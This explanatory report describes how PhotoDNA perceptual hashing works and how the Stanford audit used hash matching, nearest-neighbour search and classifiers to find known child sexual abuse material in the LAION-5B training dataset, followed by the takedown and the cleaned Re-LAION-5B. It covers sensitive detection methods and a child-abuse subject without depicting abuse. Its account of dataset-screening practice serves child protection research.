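# PhotoDNA Hash Matching and the Discovery of Abuse Imagery in LAION-5B

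## PhotoDNA, hash lists and the LAION-5B dataset

Microsoft and Dartmouth College began work on PhotoDNA in 2009 to recognise copies of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The program turns a picture into a short string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that a child protection body has already judged to be CSAM. Online platforms mostly use it to check user uploads. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used it to check LAION-5B, an open collection of links to 5.85 billion web images. Developers had trained well-known image generators on parts of the collection. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM.

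Researchers cannot check a dataset for CSAM in the ordinary way, by drawing a sample and looking at it. CSAM is illegal in the United States and most other jurisdictions, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) noted, and a researcher may not search for it or open a suspected image to confirm what it shows. Viewing every image would take too long in any case. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that someone who spent one second on each image in LAION-5B, working eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years.

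So the auditors had to recognise images without seeing them. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content. They compared hashes, reported the matches, and relied on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) to confirm them where possible. C3P can view and verify such images, according to a copy of a news story in the AI Incident Database. The reliability of the resulting count depends on what a match between two hashes means.

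### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 reads every byte of a file and computes a short string from them. The same file gives the same string on any computer. If someone opens a photograph and saves it again at slightly lower quality, it looks the same, but many of its bytes change, and nobody comparing the old and new strings could tell that they came from the same picture.

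Engineers design cryptographic hashes to behave this way. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, explains that two identical cryptographic hashes almost always come from identical files, so a match is nearly certain to be correct. But the method finds only exact copies. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash, as ICMEC's *PhotoDNA* points out, and pictures on the web are constantly resized and reformatted.

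A perceptual hash is computed from how the picture looks. In the simplest example Ofcom works through, the program turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. This produces a string of 25 digits. Saving the lighthouse picture again at lower quality hardly changes which squares are brighter than average, so the string stays the same or nearly the same.

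Perceptual hashes therefore match by degrees, and someone has to set the match threshold, which is how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A perceptual hash describes the layout of a whole image, not what the image depicts. Ofcom gives the example that two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. Microsoft likewise stresses that PhotoDNA is not facial recognition and cannot identify a person or an object. It can find another copy of a listed picture, but not a new picture of the same child.

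### How PhotoDNA computes and compares

Microsoft has not disclosed the full PhotoDNA algorithm. In its one-sentence public description, the program converts an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each square. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed the algorithm more fully from the developers' papers, a Microsoft presentation and other people's attempts at reconstruction, though details of the real program may differ.

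According to this account, the program first reduces the picture to a greyscale thumbnail less than thirty pixels across. This removes colour and fine detail, which make up most of the difference between a resaved copy and its original. The program then divides the thumbnail into 36 overlapping cells, six rows of six, and measures the brightness gradients in each, or how steeply the picture gets lighter or darker from one pixel to the next. It adds up the increases and the decreases separately, once horizontally and once vertically, which makes four sums per cell. The sums are near zero in a cell of clear sky, while at least one is large in a cell where the white tower meets a dark sea. The program stores each sum in one byte as a whole number from 0 to 255, recording anything larger as 255. With four numbers for each of the 36 cells, the hash is 144 bytes long.

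Measuring gradients works better than measuring brightness when someone lightens the whole photograph a little, because every pixel shifts together and the differences between neighbouring pixels stay roughly the same.

To compare two hashes, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance: subtract each number in one hash from the number in the same position in the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. For hashes *a* and *b* this is

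d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²].

A toy version with four cells and two numbers per cell, one for horizontal and one for vertical change, shows the procedure. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the lighthouse is on a list, which is possible because Microsoft keeps a database of benign images for customers to test their systems on.

| Picture | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
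|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse, the listed file | 120, 30 | 45, 200 | 80, 10 | 60, 150 |
| Lighthouse, saved at lower quality | 118, 32 | 45, 197 | 81, 10 | 62, 148 |
| Market stall | 40, 110 | 95, 60 | 20, 130 | 170, 30 |

The differences between the listed lighthouse and its resaved copy are 2, 2, 0, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 26, so the distance is about 5.1. The squared differences between the lighthouse and the market stall add up to 79,400, so the distance is about 282. With a threshold of 20, only the resaved copy matches.

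The threshold of 20 was a choice. At 5, the program would have missed the resaved copy, and at 300 it would have matched the market stall to the lighthouse. Steinebach knows of no official threshold for PhotoDNA and treats it as the user's decision, so what counts as "a PhotoDNA match" depends on the threshold chosen, as do the error rates.

Companies can run the software themselves or send images to a cloud service. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ* describes the service as free, open only to customers who pass a case-by-case review, and reserved for detecting child exploitation images. It is intended for businesses that host other people's content. The customer submits an image over the internet, and the service converts it to a hash without storing the image or requiring anyone at either end to look at it.

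### Who decides what goes on a hash list

A match shows that one picture closely resembles another on a list. People who looked at the listed picture had already judged it to be CSAM.

The largest list with a published size belongs to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the files behind it come mainly from companies. US law requires online services that become aware of suspected CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 29.4 million images in the companies' reports for that year, of which 13.9 million were distinct. Analysts examine suspected files and label them with the type of content and the child's estimated age range. They review an image at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before its hash is added to the list for technology companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million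 hashes with 78 companies, all participating voluntarily. Its analysts had labelled 77.1 million files by then, so the shared list is a fairly narrow selection of the files they have examined.

Google also contributes hashes to NCMEC's database and counts them in its *Transparency Report*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that later supplied LAION with further lists, has shared its hashes through a platform at NCMEC since December 2019, according to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019). At the end of 2025, the IWF's list contained 3,224,085 hashes, about 95 per cent of them of still images, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it. Adding this figure to NCMEC's would probably count many images twice.

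C3P, a Canadian charity, gathers its material differently. It runs the country's public tipline and Project Arachnid, a platform that searches the open and dark web for known CSAM and sends removal notices to the companies hosting it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes this work without giving the size of the list behind it. NCMEC gives hashes to companies, which then search their own systems, whereas C3P answers queries through an interface to Arachnid and has staff who can look at an image and say what it is. C3P combined image matching with manual review in a later check of another research dataset. The Stanford team could not review images itself, so C3P's ability to do so mattered more to the team than the length of any list.

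The published safeguards for the lists' accuracy are the organisations' own. NCMEC has its three reviews. At the IWF, assessors grade every image by eye and a separate team checks their work, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *All-time hash data*. The same page says that when assessors cannot tell from an image alone whether the person shown is under 18, they draw on information from a British government database about victims whom the police have identified. Outsiders can hardly repeat these checks, because the law that keeps researchers from viewing CSAM also keeps them from auditing a list of it. Ofcom counts the need to trust databases that are difficult to scrutinise among the method's limitations. Repeated human review is good reason to think that gross mistakes are rare, but it does not provide an error rate.

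### What LAION-5B contains

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit that publishes datasets and software for machine learning. It released LAION-5B in March 2022. Companies such as OpenAI and Google had already trained image models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, but had not released those datasets. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) wanted to give researchers elsewhere a comparable one.

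The LAION team assembled the dataset automatically, without a person choosing what went in. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image with alt-text, the short description a site owner can attach to a picture for readers who cannot see it. Their software downloaded each image and ran it and its text through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a fitting description have similar embeddings, so the software discarded pairs whose similarity fell below a fixed threshold (0.28 for English text, 0.26 for everything else). This removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates and left 2.32 billion pairs with English text, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine.

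LAION published what is in effect a very long table. Each row has an image's web address, caption, height, width and CLIP similarity, and two scores between 0 and 1, one for the likelihood of a watermark and the other for the likelihood that the image is "unsafe". The table does not include the images themselves. LAION did not keep the raw images, according to the datasheet in the appendix to *LAION-5B*, which also does not guarantee that the links will keep working.

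The unsafe score comes from a classifier that LAION trained on CLIP embeddings to detect sexual content. At the dataset's release, Beaumont (2022) reported in *LAION-5B* that the classifier was right for 96 per cent of a test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images. About 3 per cent of the dataset, or some 175 million records, scored above 0.5 and so counted as unsafe. LAION deliberately kept these records. Schuhmann and colleagues preferred to label offensive material and let users decide, partly so that others could study how to clean such collections. The score does not estimate whether an image is illegal or how old anyone in it is.

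LAION did try to remove illegal content. When the Stanford findings came out, LAION (2023) replied that it had applied "rigorous filters" before release and referred readers to four steps in an August 2021 announcement. That announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), was about a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. It describes using CLIP to estimate whether an image was sexual by comparing its embedding with those of a list of category words. If the image was classed as sexual or doubtful, the software searched the caption for words relating to children and deleted the record if it found any. A further step similarly compared the image's embedding with categories relating to minors. For LAION-5B, Beaumont says only that the team used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content "to the possible extent".

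None of these steps compares an image with a hash list. The filter classified pictures using a general-purpose model and the accompanying text, so even images that child protection bodies had known for years had to be classified afresh. Schuhmann considered the procedure very cautious because inspection showed that it removed many harmless images, but a filter can do that and still miss the images it is meant to catch. In a hand-checked sample of 3,456 records from LAION-400M, the automatic label caught four explicit images and missed eight. Twelve images are too few for a reliable rate, and the label is only the first stage of the filter, but images labelled harmless at that stage never reached the caption check. Some large companies have since begun routinely screening training data for CSAM. In 2025, Amazon alone sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of potential CSAM in AI training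 datasets.

In the datasheet, LAION advised against using the dataset as it was for any model put into production, and Schuhmann and colleagues recommended academic use only. Commercial developers used it anyway. The makers of Stable Diffusion, the most widely known open image generator of the time, trained it on the English part of LAION-5B and on two subsets of the full dataset, one of high-resolution pictures and one of attractive ones. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had helped pay for the dataset. Buschek and Thorp list Midjourney as another generator trained partly on LAION-5B. Google trained its Imagen model partly on the older LAION-400M and decided in 2022 not to release it, after an audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. OpenAI said that it did not use LAION's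 data.

Anyone who trains on LAION-5B has to download the images first. LAION supplied a tool for this, and Beaumont estimated that downloading the entire collection would take a week on ten machines. LAION could truthfully say that it distributed only links, but every developer who followed the links ended up with the image files on a disk. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it.

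## How the Stanford audit found the images

People working with LAION's data had suspected for about two years that it contained CSAM. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 exchange on LAION's chat server, in which a researcher asked how the organisation handled illegal material. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, answered that the team had tried to remove it but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, a few months after the release of LAION-5B, someone reported a record with a worrying caption to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share datasets and models. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on the dataset replied that the link was dead but the team had removed the record anyway because of its caption.

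Others thought the suspicion was unfounded. After the AI researcher Alex Champandard raised it publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. Schuhmann told Bloomberg in 2023 that he knew of none in LAION-5B, but said he had not reviewed the data "in great depth", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

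In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained why the question of whether LAION-5B contained abuse imagery had stayed open. All the evidence was anecdotal. People had seen captions that suggested abuse, but a caption is only a site owner's description of a picture, and the law kept anyone from following the link to check. Anyone who came across such an image would have had to report it.

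The audit began when Champandard found a record whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation and passed it to Thiel, who was already working on the subject. Earlier in 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had published a report on the use of image generators to make CSAM with Thorn, a non-profit that builds child safety technology. The observatory had access to PhotoDNA because it runs all the social media content it collects through the service to avoid storing abuse images. It submitted the suspect links from the tip to PhotoDNA and found no matches.

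That result was largely inconclusive, because the links might have led to harmless pictures with ugly captions, pictures that had since gone offline, or CSAM that no child protection body had yet listed. But it led Thiel to ask how to search the dataset properly, and he began that search in September 2023.

### Choosing which links to check

Thiel recalled that Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepts five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links in LAION-5B would take about 37 years, even without pauses or failures.

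The team could query only 432,000 records a day, so it had to sample. A random sample would have been nearly useless. If, for example, one record in a million were known CSAM, the team would have found nothing on most days. It needed a way to pick out the records most likely to be CSAM before querying them.

Thiel narrowed the search mainly by starting with the images that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit, though he also selected some samples by the wording of their captions. Even so, roughly 175 million records had an unsafe score above LAION's cut-off of 0.5, and checking them all with PhotoDNA would have taken more than thirteen months.

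Thiel told Hendrix that the team worked on hundreds of thousands of images and that even this became slow. The Register reported that the team examined more than 32 million data points. The two figures are compatible if the team sorted or compared most of the 32 million records without sending them to Microsoft. Even by the larger count, the audit covered only about half of one per cent of the collection's 5.85 billion entries.

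Thiel reported that most of the CSAM he found had an unsafe score above 90 per cent. This partly reflects the CSAM in the dataset, but it is also partly because he sampled high-scoring images first. Images that LAION's classifier had wrongly scored as harmless had little chance of entering that first sample.

### What happened to a link

For each selected record, Stanford sent Microsoft only the web address. The PhotoDNA service fetched the image and checked it against the hashes of known CSAM, so Stanford's machines did not download the image at this stage. If the service reported a match, the team recorded the address and passed it to C3P through the Project Arachnid interface.

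C3P's staff could lawfully open the images. They sorted the hits by type of abuse, marked those in which they could not judge the person's age, and discarded any that did not show abuse. 404 Media describes a hash match as definite, known CSAM, but Thiel said more cautiously in the interview that false positives were unlikely but there would be some.

He wanted false matches removed because the confirmed images would be the starting points for a further search. In his example, if PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a photograph of a toaster and nobody had checked, the next step would have been to search for more toasters.

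### Three further layers

The next step was a nearest-neighbour search, which used the embeddings that CLIP had computed for every image in the dataset. An embedding can be treated as the coordinates of a point. CLIP places pictures of similar things close together, so a program can start from one picture's point and list the points nearest to it. Thiel compared this to a reverse image search that matches pictures more by theme than by appearance.

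In the earlier lighthouse example, PhotoDNA finds the same photograph saved at lower quality, while a nearest-neighbour search also finds other photographs of that lighthouse, then other lighthouses, and then perhaps a water tower. A nearest-neighbour match is much weaker evidence, and the audit used the search only to propose candidates, which then went through PhotoDNA like everything else. The approach worked because, as 404 Media reports, related images of the same victims were clustered together. It also found images that the first sample had left out because their unsafe scores were too low.

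Neither of these steps could identify CSAM that was on no list. For that, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. The team ran the classifier in a temporary cloud environment on candidates that PhotoDNA had not flagged, and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Human review mattered far more here than for the hash matches, because analysts had already judged the pictures that PhotoDNA matched but might never have seen the ones the classifier scored highly. Thiel reports that outside parties verified many of these new candidates.

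In the last layer, the team returned to exact matching. LAION's metadata included cryptographic hashes of images, and the team compared these with a database of hashes of known CSAM that NCMEC let them use. Thiel considered the method weak because any change to a file breaks the match, but the collection held billions of images, and enough unaltered copies had survived for the method to find a number of them. Comparing two lists of hashes is also faster than sending links to Microsoft, which is limited to five queries a second, and it works for images that are no longer online because their hashes are already in the metadata.

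Five organisations shared the work. Stanford chose the records and ran the searches, Microsoft's service did the perceptual matching, and Thorn supplied the classifier. NCMEC provided the exact hashes and guidance on the work, as Axios reported. C3P was the only organisation that looked at the images. Stanford reported the addresses it had found to NCMEC and C3P so that they could get the images taken offline.

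### One segment, worked through

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures that show how the layers worked together on the first segment of LAION-2B-multi, the part of LAION-5B with non-English captions.

The first pass through PhotoDNA produced 27 matches. The team ran a nearest-neighbour search from each and found 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 819, or just under 30 per cent, were no longer online, which agrees with the share of dead links Thiel gives for the whole audit. PhotoDNA matched 88 of the remaining 1,954.

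That is a hit rate of 4.5 per cent, which was very good for deciding what to check next, though it would be terrible for a method that claimed to identify CSAM by itself. Sending 2,773 addresses to Microsoft at five a second takes a little over nine minutes, and it yielded more than three times as many hits as the whole first pass over the segment. PhotoDNA found no listed picture that resembled the remaining 1,866 images, so they could have been either harmless or unlisted CSAM, which is the kind of uncertain case Thorn's classifier was there to examine.

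The 88 hits came from 43 different pictures. For each match, PhotoDNA returns an identifier for the listed picture, so the team could tell when two records led to copies of the same one. Each picture appeared about twice on average in this segment, and some appeared up to eight times.

### The totals, and why outlets gave different ones

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM across the dataset, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. 404 Media reports these figures, and most other coverage agrees. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report more than 3,200 suspected images in their Associated Press article, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. The Register also gives 1,008 and notes that some of the images occur more than once. LAION later described the 1,008 as links, which is more exact because the dataset is a table of web addresses.

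Of the audit's 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 were validated. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed rather than rejected, so these figures do not show that the audit was right 31 per cent of the time. C3P confirmed matches "where possible", in the Stanford Internet Observatory's words, and it could not open a picture that had gone offline. Some of the 2,218 were probably exact matches with NCMEC's hashes, which are about as reliable as a match can be. Others may have rested on weaker evidence. The proportion of each matters for one of the report's most quoted claims, that anyone holding a copy of LAION-5B filled in late 2023 possesses "thousands of illegal images". Since only about one thousand were validated, that claim depends on accepting many of the suspected images as well, or allowing for those the audit missed. Both steps are reasonable because hash matches rarely go wrong, but they make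 the claim an inference rather than a count like the 1,008.

News coverage gives two other totals. *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023), published in The Verge, reports at least 1,679 illegal images. This figure does not match the 3,226 suspected entries, the 1,008 validated ones, or the difference between them. 404 Media gives the 3,226 and 1,008 figures but also reports that the researchers identified at least 2,000 suspected entries and confirmed them with third parties, which is inconsistent with 1,008 validations.

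The most likely explanation for the 1,679 figure is that the report's text changed while journalists were writing about it. Stanford shared the report with at least one outlet before publishing it on 20 December 2023, and the university's record of Thiel's report lists seven later modifications, three on the following day and the last in April 2024. The record gives only the dates of these changes, not the numbers in each version, so this explanation remains a guess.

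The audit's totals cannot be reliably scaled up to the whole dataset, because Thiel deliberately examined the records where CSAM was most likely. He found about one suspected instance for every 10,000 data points examined, and applying that rate to all of LAION-5B would give an unreliable figure of nearly 600,000. He did consider his count too low because of the limits of hash matching. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had scanned no other dataset, and that other public ones might contain such images too.

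### From the dataset to the models

The Stanford Internet Observatory went beyond the audit's count when it said in its announcement that image generators such as Stable Diffusion "are trained directly on CSAM". The audit examined a dataset, and an image in it could have reached a model only if its record was in the part of LAION-5B that the developers used, the picture was still online when they downloaded the images, and no filter removed it before training.

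The second condition probably held more often than the audit could show. The early versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, so their developers downloaded images that had disappeared by the time Thiel checked the links. On the other two conditions, Thiel argued that the first models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the material LAION's classifier had labelled unsafe, and that most of the CSAM he found was in that material.

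Stability AI disputed this. It told 404 Media that the report covered LAION-5B as a whole, whereas the company had trained its models on "a filtered subset of that dataset" and then fine-tuned them to reduce any remaining bad behaviour. It added that another company, RunwayML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that most concerned Thiel, and that Stability AI's own service screened users' prompts and the resulting pictures.

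The first part of the reply is fair, because the totals cover the whole dataset, and the segment with the 27 initial matches belongs to its non-English portion, while Stable Diffusion's makers relied heavily on the English one. But a subset can also be "filtered" for high resolution or attractive pictures, which does nothing in particular to remove CSAM. Stability AI declined to tell The Register whether any of the material had ended up in its models. According to The Register's article, Stable Diffusion 2.0 added filters to keep unsafe images out of the training data, which suggests that the filtering for 1.5 had been weaker. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was therefore probably trained on some CSAM, but nobody outside the companies has shown which images or how many.

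It is harder to say whether those images changed what the model can do. Until then, researchers had assumed that generators produced abuse imagery by combining what they learned from adult pornography with what they learned from ordinary pictures of children, which a model can do without having seen any abuse images. Thiel did not reject that explanation, but wrote that although the amount of CSAM present did not necessarily have a drastic effect on the output beyond this ability to combine, it "likely does still exert influence".

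The evidence supports little more than the claim that the images likely influenced models trained on them. The methods Thiel lists all search for images in data and do not measure this influence. To measure it, someone would have to compare a model trained with the images against an otherwise identical one trained without them, and for CSAM that experiment would be a crime in most places. The proportions do not suggest a large general effect, since 3,226 suspected instances in 5.85 billion records is about one in 1.8 million. Some press coverage was less cautious, with O'Brien and Hadero stating as fact that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce realistic abuse imagery.

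The report's concern about repeated images has a firmer basis. The more often a picture occurs in the training data, the more likely a model is to produce something that resembles it, according to MediaPost. A picture that appears eight times in one segment therefore has a disproportionate influence. Thiel worried that a model might reproduce the likeness of particular children whose abuse images had circulated for years. This could happen even if the images had no noticeable effect on the model's output in general. The audit established that images were repeated, but it did not test whether any model had reproduced a victim's likeness.

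Thiel's advice on models did not depend on settling any of this. He recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures. His reasons included the explicit images of adults and the ordinary pictures of children in the training data, as well as the CSAM. Nine days after publication, he told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of such models and that he knew of no platform that had removed one. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, told O'Brien and Hadero "We can't take that back," doubting that removal could achieve much for copies people had already downloaded.

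## The takedown and the cleaned Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. It called the withdrawal temporary and also took down its other datasets, including the older LAION-400M. In its statement that day, LAION said it was already working with the IWF to find and remove suspect content, and it invited the Stanford researchers to join. It had also spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, and it noted that Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, required immediate deletion of the CSAM data.

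LAION also deleted data from the facilities it could reach and urged everyone using LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links and images, but it could not force them to. People who had downloaded the table since March 2022 still had it, along with any images they had downloaded from its links. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that stopping the distribution of an open dataset is hard when no central authority hosts the data. The Observatory asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them, according to PBS.

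Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws usually concern deliberate possession, and nobody was sure how they applied to someone with a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion.

The withdrawal did not remove any pictures from the web. Nate Tyler, a LAION spokesperson, told Fortune (2024) that deleting a link from the dataset leaves the content where it is. Getting the pictures taken down was left to NCMEC and C3P.

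The withdrawal did not affect models that developers had already trained, because a trained model runs without the dataset. *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) quotes Thiel as saying, "The damage done by those early models will be with us for a bit."

### The dispute over disclosure

When LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024, it complained that it had first heard of Stanford's report from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the affected organisation first, so that it can fix a fault before others exploit it. LAION argued that Stanford's failure to do this had kept the links in circulation longer than necessary.

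Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* gives a slightly different account, in which LAION took the dataset offline after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. Gizmodo does not identify the sender, but the two accounts agree if it was a journalist.

Stanford does not appear to have published a reply. The closest is an earlier remark by Thiel, who told Hendrix that the outside party who first came to Stanford had been unable to get anyone to act. Axios reported that developers had been pointing out at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023. 404 Media had already reported the 2021 chat in which LAION's lead engineer admitted that illegal material might have slipped through, and repeated the point in *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

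None of this fully answers the complaint. The engineer's admission would be true of almost any collection scraped from the web, and the original tip had produced no PhotoDNA matches. Stanford later had confirmed matches, which are a much better reason to withdraw a dataset. LAION acted the day it heard of them, so an earlier private warning would probably have prevented some downloads.

But LAION could have started looking before Stanford reported its findings. It had computed hashes of the dataset's images in March 2023 and had partnered with the IWF before the report came out. By its own chronology, it first compared the dataset with an IWF list in February 2024. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out all the known CSAM if it had consulted a child safety organisation while assembling the dataset.

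### Why LAION could not simply delete the links

Thiel began the project expecting to find the images, get them out of the datasets and be finished. But developers keep public datasets in repositories with version control, which records every change. If LAION had removed only the suspect records, the change log would have been a public list of addresses leading to CSAM. Erasing the log would not have solved the problem, because people could still compare their old copies with the new one. 404 Media called such a list "a roadmap", and Thiel was not sure that publishing one would be legal.

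By the time his report appeared, he thought sites should stop hosting the LAION datasets, with a possible exception for research copies. He told Hendrix that if people kept using the datasets, someone would have to rebuild them more drastically, for instance by removing all explicit images or all images of children.

LAION chose a milder version of that second course. It removed tens of millions of other records along with the suspect ones, so comparing the old and new tables produces a very large pool of mostly neutral links without identifying the illegal ones. People with old copies can clean them by deleting every record that is missing from the new table, which removes the suspect links without revealing which they were. LAION considers this approach safe.

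However, it protects people only if those holding old copies do it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of a later web-scraped collection, DataComp, argues that filters cannot guarantee removal and that curators also need ways to take down harmful data after release and update the models trained on it. Hugging Face has disabled at least one upload of the original dataset. Its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the cleaned version.

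### Matching hashes without opening links

LAION announced the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION had found the suspect links by matching cryptographic hashes rather than PhotoDNA or other perceptual hashes, so the check could find only exact copies of listed files.

LAION could make the comparison because it already had hashes from March 2023, which it had computed for another purpose. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had studied how an attacker might poison a dataset made of links. Someone who gains control of a web address can replace the picture behind it, and a stored hash lets people who download the picture later detect the change. A year later, LAION could check the stored hashes against the lists from child protection bodies without opening a link or downloading a picture.

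C3P supplied 14 million hashes and the IWF 2.2 million, nearly all of them MD5 hashes of images. These 16.2 million hashes probably represent fewer distinct pictures, because each resaved copy of a picture has its own MD5 hash and the two organisations may have listed some of the same files. The IWF also supplied hashes of web addresses. Only someone who already has a listed address can identify it from its hash. Thiel added 3,114 SHA hashes, presumably of images that his audit had flagged.

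| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the three | | 2,861 |
| Distinct links removed | | 2,236 |

The sum is 625 higher than the number of links removed because some links matched more than one list. The IWF had only 18 matches, so C3P's list and Thiel's must have had between 607 and 625 links in common. C3P's list therefore matched just over 500 links that Thiel's did not, and Thiel's matched about 1,100 that C3P's did not.

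Those 1,100 links are probably PhotoDNA's indirect contribution to the clean-up. Where PhotoDNA recognised a resaved copy of a listed picture, Thiel could give LAION the copy's own exact hash. Some of the 1,100 may instead point to new images that Thorn's classifier picked out.

At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, and LAION does not explain why. Websites may have recompressed some of the pictures between March 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and the audit that autumn.

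LAION says the 2,236 links include the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated for Stanford. It calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead by then.

Hash lists did not help with photographs of children that contained no illegal content but might reveal private information about them. In May 2024, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch sent LAION a list of links to such photographs. LAION counted 399 links. It could lawfully view these photographs and confirmed private information in only some of them, but it removed every link that matched Han's list.

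Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the photographs it had identified were gone from the new release. It had counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in them. This total is far higher than the number of links LAION counted, possibly because one photograph can show several children. Human Rights Watch had reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, or fewer than about 5,900 records, and expected many more identifiable children to remain in it.

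### Two versions and their totals

The 2,236 matched links are a tiny share of what LAION removed. Most of the removals it reported came from two broader rules, both based on the unsafe score.

The first version, Re-LAION-5B-research, leaves out a record if its score is above 0.95 and its text also triggers a keyword filter. LAION built the filter from recommendations by major child protection organisations, which it does not appear to have consulted for the original dataset. Because a record has to meet both conditions to be left out, this version keeps much explicit material.

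The second version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, is a subset of the first that leaves out every record with a score above 0.45, whatever its text. LAION chose that threshold after looking at earlier snapshots of the dataset and judging that it would remove most of the sexual content.

| | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule | Above 0.95, with suspicious keywords | Above 0.45, with or without keywords |
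| Removals LAION reports | 65 million | 176 million |
| Pairs remaining | 5.53 billion | About 5.35 billion |
| Fewer than the original 5.85 billion | About 320 million | About 500 million |

The 65 million reported removals explain only about a fifth of the difference in size between LAION-5B and the research version of Re-LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues reported 5.85 billion pairs in the original. LAION gives the total for Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 pairs, which agrees with the sizes it lists on Hugging Face for the three parts of the research version. That version is about 320 million pairs smaller than the original, and the reported removals leave some 260 million of those pairs unaccounted for.

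The safe version has a similar gap. The sizes LAION lists for the version's three parts add up to about 5.35 billion pairs. LAION describes the 176 million as removed from the original dataset, but the number fits much better as the difference between the two new versions. If LAION removed 65 million pairs first and 176 million afterwards, the safe version is also about 260 million pairs smaller than expected, which would mean that both versions started from a table already smaller than the original.

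Rounding cannot explain a gap this large, although the 65 million figure is probably an estimate itself. LAION gives 1.121 per cent as the share removed from both the English part and the whole dataset, so it may have measured the share in one and applied it to the other. The missing records might be ones LAION had no stored hash for, for instance because their pictures had already disappeared by March 2023. This is a guess, and LAION does not mention dropping such records in its announcement.

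Because of the gap, an outsider cannot reproduce the new tables from the old one by following the published rules, even though LAION presents the project as fully reproducible. The gap does not suggest that suspect links remain.

LAION released both versions behind a form on Hugging Face that asks for the user's affiliation and consent. It still strongly advises against industrial use, especially building products on the datasets as they stand. But their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, so the advice is not legally binding, like the similar warning that developers disregarded in 2022.

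### The models left in circulation

Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. He said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. He had similarly told Hendrix in December 2023 that most of the harm lay in the models and that limiting access to the datasets did little to reduce it.

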